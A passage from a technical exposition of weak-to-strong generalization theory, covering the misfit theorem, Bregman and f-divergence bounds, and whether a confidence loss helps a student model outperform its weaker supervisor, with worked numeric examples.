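| 79% | 3.8 | 21 | −5.8 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 10 | −8.0 |

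Extra disagreements with the supervisor raise the student's accuracy only if more than half of them fall on the supervisor's errors. Counted in questions instead of rates, this condition is the same for every supervisor. A more accurate supervisor makes fewer errors, so the student has to find them more precisely and gains less from doing so. If the supervisor is 90 percent accurate, even a perfect student gains only ten percentage points.

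The condition applies only to the disagreements that the confidence loss adds. Suppose the supervisor gets 79 of 100 questions right, and a naive student rejects 8 of the supervisor's 21 errors and 4 of its correct answers, scoring 83. If the loss then makes the student reject 2 more errors and 4 more correct answers, it scores 81. The student is still more accurate than its supervisor and is right in 10 of their 18 disagreements, but the loss has lowered its accuracy.

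The ratio alone can't predict whether the loss will help or hurt, because the ratio depends only on the supervisor. In the BoolQ reversal, the loss hurt under the weaker supervisor and helped under the stronger one, where the ratio is twice as high.

The condition is stricter with more than two classes, because a student can replace one wrong answer with another. If the student is right in a fraction r of its new disagreements with wrong labels, the ratio becomes w / ((1 − w) · r). At w = 0.65, lowering r from 1 to 0.5 raises the ratio from 1.9 to 3.7. This may partly explain the poor results on some image datasets with hundreds of classes.

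### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result for regression, where models predict numbers and error is the average squared distance from the truth. They call the average squared distance between the student's and the supervisor's predictions the misfit. Under their assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

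The student therefore beats its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two differ. The supervisor can be any function, but the theorem needs three conditions on the student:

- It chooses from a convex set of functions, which contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Linear functions of a frozen model's internal features form such a set.
- The true function is in the set, an assumption called realizability.
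- The student is the member of the set closest to the weak labels over the whole data distribution, with no other term in its objective.

The proof treats each function as a point, and the student is the point in the set nearest to the supervisor. The truth is also in the set, and because the set is convex, so is the straight line from the student to the truth. No step along that line can bring the student closer to the supervisor, because the student is already the nearest point. The lines from the student to the truth and to the supervisor must therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

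In a small example, the right answer to two questions is 1, the supervisor answers 4 and 0, and the student has to give both the same answer. The answer closest to the weak labels is 2. The supervisor's error is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5 and the misfit is 4. The student's error is 1, exactly the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for finite data and a student that can only approximate the truth, which adds error terms to the bound. These terms matter in practice. In one experiment, they trained a student under each of eight supervisors to predict lipophilicity, a chemical property of molecules. In all eight cases, the student's error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit, by 0.04 to 0.17, with student errors of 1.07 to 1.24. Even so, the student with the lowest value of supervisor error minus misfit was the most accurate.

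### Disagreement from an added term

It is tempting to conclude that a loss that raises disagreement must raise accuracy. The theorem doesn't support this, because its misfit is what remains when the student has moved as close to the weak labels as its set of functions allows. The confidence loss deliberately holds the student away from that nearest point, so the third condition fails. Without that condition, only an equation remains:

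student's error = supervisor's error − misfit + 2 · average of (student − truth) · (student − supervisor)

When the other two conditions hold, the last term can be positive anywhere except at the nearest point. The table continues the two-question example and adds a term that moves the student's answer away from 2.

| Student's answer to both questions | Misfit | Supervisor's error minus misfit | Student's actual error |
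|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (nearest to the weak labels) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | −3 | 9 |

The students that answer 1 and 3 disagree with the supervisor by the same amount, but the first has no error and the second has four times the naive student's error. The student that answers 4 has twice the naive student's misfit and does worse than the supervisor, whose error is 5.

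The theorem can still apply if the blended labels take the place of the weak ones. In a squared-error version of the confidence loss, a student that settles at the point nearest to its blended labels improves on those labels by at least its misfit with them. But the blended labels may be worse than the supervisor's. Suppose the right answer is 1, the weak label is 0.7 and the mixing weight is 0.5. If the student's hardened prediction is 1, the blended target is 0.85 and the squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.02. If the hardened prediction is 0, the target is 0.35 and the squared error rises to 0.42. This extension of the theorem is not a published result, and the benefit it predicts still depends on whether the student's own answers are right.

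Disagreement can also go with lower accuracy when training doesn't force the student to disagree. Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles in a simulation, so that two-layer networks learned from eight-layer ones. The misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy relative to its supervisor, because the student couldn't represent the truth as well as the supervisor.

Li and Cai give an example in which the same amount of disagreement can leave the student better or worse than the supervisor. Let u, z and v be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v, and the student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z. Their misfit is 1. If the truth is ½u + v, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student is worse by 1. If the truth is −½u − v, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so the student is better by 3. Realizability fails in both cases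 because the truth depends on v, which the student can't use.

Nothing in the unlabeled data distinguishes the two cases. Li and Cai prove that, in one of them, any method without true labels is wrong at least half the time about whether the student gained. A developer who sees that the confidence loss has lowered agreement therefore can't reliably tell without true labels whether the student gained.

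The amount of disagreement limits how far the student's accuracy can be from its supervisor's, in either direction. On a yes/no task, a student that disagrees on 20 of 100 questions scores at most 20 points above or below its supervisor. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar limit for a family of distances between probability distributions. The difference between the two models' errors is at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. The student therefore has to disagree with its supervisor to outperform it, but more disagreement also allows a larger drop in accuracy.

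### A theorem without convexity

Convexity rules out most classifiers, because the step that turns scores into probabilities makes the set of possible students non-convex. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* drops both convexity and realizability. It covers a family of error measures (Bregman divergences) that includes squared error and KL divergence, and it averages over the randomness in training both models:

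student's expected error ≤ supervisor's expected error − expected misfit + ε

The student no longer has to be the nearest point, so the theorem also covers students trained with the confidence loss. The correction ε replaces the dropped conditions. For squared error, ε is twice the product of the square root of the student's error and the root-mean-square distance between the student and its "posterior mean" teacher. That teacher is the probability-weighted average of all the supervisors that could have produced this student.

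Suppose that all supervisors share an error of 2 in the same direction and vary randomly around it with a variance of 1, so their expected squared error is 4 + 1 = 5. A student that lands on their average has a misfit of 1, an error of 4 and an ε of 0. If an added term then moves the student by 1 in either direction, the misfit rises to 2. The student's error falls to 1 if it moves towards the truth and rises to 9 if it moves away. In the second case ε is 2 · 3 · 1 = 6 and the bound is 5 − 2 + 6 = 9. This is above the supervisors' error of 5, so the bound no longer guarantees that the student beats its supervisor.

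In the example, the guaranteed gain comes from removing the errors that differ between supervisors. A student at the average still has the error they share. In a simplified regression model, the paper proves that ε vanishes as the student grows while the misfit stays above zero, so a large enough student improves on its supervisor. This result is for ordinary ridge regression on weak labels, with no confidence term.

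### Theorems about a confidence term

The same paper comes closest to a theoretical argument for the confidence loss. When cross-entropy measures the error, its bound becomes

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − reverse cross-entropy + entropy of the student's predictions + ε

where the reverse cross-entropy is between supervisor and student. The paper concludes that confident, low-entropy predictions favor a gain, and describes the 2023 loss as consistent with this.

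The argument is weaker than it looks because reverse cross-entropy also changes when the student becomes more confident. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.7 and the student's probability for it rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The student's entropy falls by 0.29, but the reverse cross-entropy falls by 0.17, so the bound improves by only 0.12 if ε stays the same. If the answer is wrong, the student's actual cross-entropy on that question rises from 1.20 to 2.30. The bound can remain valid on average only if other questions or ε offset such increases. Lower entropy helps when the student is right, and the inequality accounts for whether it is right only through ε.

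An exact equation from an earlier paper by Yao and colleagues makes the cost of confident mistakes clearer. For questions with one right answer, the student's gain in cross-entropy is the average of

log(student's probability for the right answer / supervisor's probability for the right answer)

If the supervisor assigns the right answer a probability of 0.7, a student that assigns it 0.9 improves cross-entropy by 0.25, and a student that assigns it 0.1 worsens cross-entropy by 1.95. It takes almost eight such gains to offset one such loss. In accuracy, the first student gains nothing and the second gets one more question wrong. The confidence loss can therefore look different depending on whether a study measures accuracy or cross-entropy. The earlier paper also proves a misfit theorem for classifiers trained with reverse KL divergence, but the theorem assumes convexity and realizability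 and doesn't include a confidence term.

*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* contains a theorem about the confidence term itself. An f-divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and KL divergence is one example. The theorem concerns a student that minimizes one f-divergence from the weak labels plus α times the confidence term. Replacing that f-divergence with another leaves the solution unchanged if a suitable function first transforms the confidence term. The function depends on both divergences and on α, and it can differ between examples.

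The theorem concerns the equivalence of training objectives. It doesn't use the true labels, so it doesn't address accuracy and holds whether or not the student's confidence is justified. The proof also treats the confidence penalty as fixed while varying the student's predictions, although the penalty depends on those predictions. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the result assumes optimal transformation functions, and that the best α may differ between divergences in practice.

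Their experiments used the untransformed confidence term with a weight of 0.5. Reverse KL divergence and Jeffreys divergence (the sum of forward and reverse KL) were usually slightly more accurate than cross-entropy on GPT-2 reward models. Squared Hellinger distance, which had done best with moderately noisy labels, lost much of its advantage when they added the term. They suggest that the term had already reduced the effect of label noise. That is possible, but they compared divergences that all included the term, so the comparison doesn't measure the term's own effect.

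Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, analyze a related idea, in which the student fits the weak labels while a penalty pulls it towards its pretrained state. In their linear model, the student's expected error is at least

(1 / (1 + η))² · supervisor's squared bias + (η / (1 + η))² · pretrained model's squared bias

plus a term that is never negative, where η is the strength of the pull. If both squared biases are 1 and η is 1, the first two terms add up to 0.5. The bound leaves room for the mixture to beat both of its sources, but not to reach the truth. The confidence loss pulls towards the student's current answer instead, which can move away from what the model knew at the start.

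Somerstep and colleagues conclude that improving the labels is better than balancing two biased sources. They prompt the strong model with some weakly labeled examples, have it write new labels, and train on those labels. Their proof assumes that the target behavior is already one of several the pretrained model could adopt.

Other recent theory leaves the confidence loss out. *From Linear to Nonlinear* lists it as future work. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study students trained to convergence without explicit regularization. In their linear regression model, the student beats its supervisor only when the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range. With too few labels, it doesn't receive enough signal, and with too many, it inherits the supervisor's noise. If the same holds for language models, a term that limits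 imitation should help most when weak labels are plentiful, but no theorem covers that case yet.
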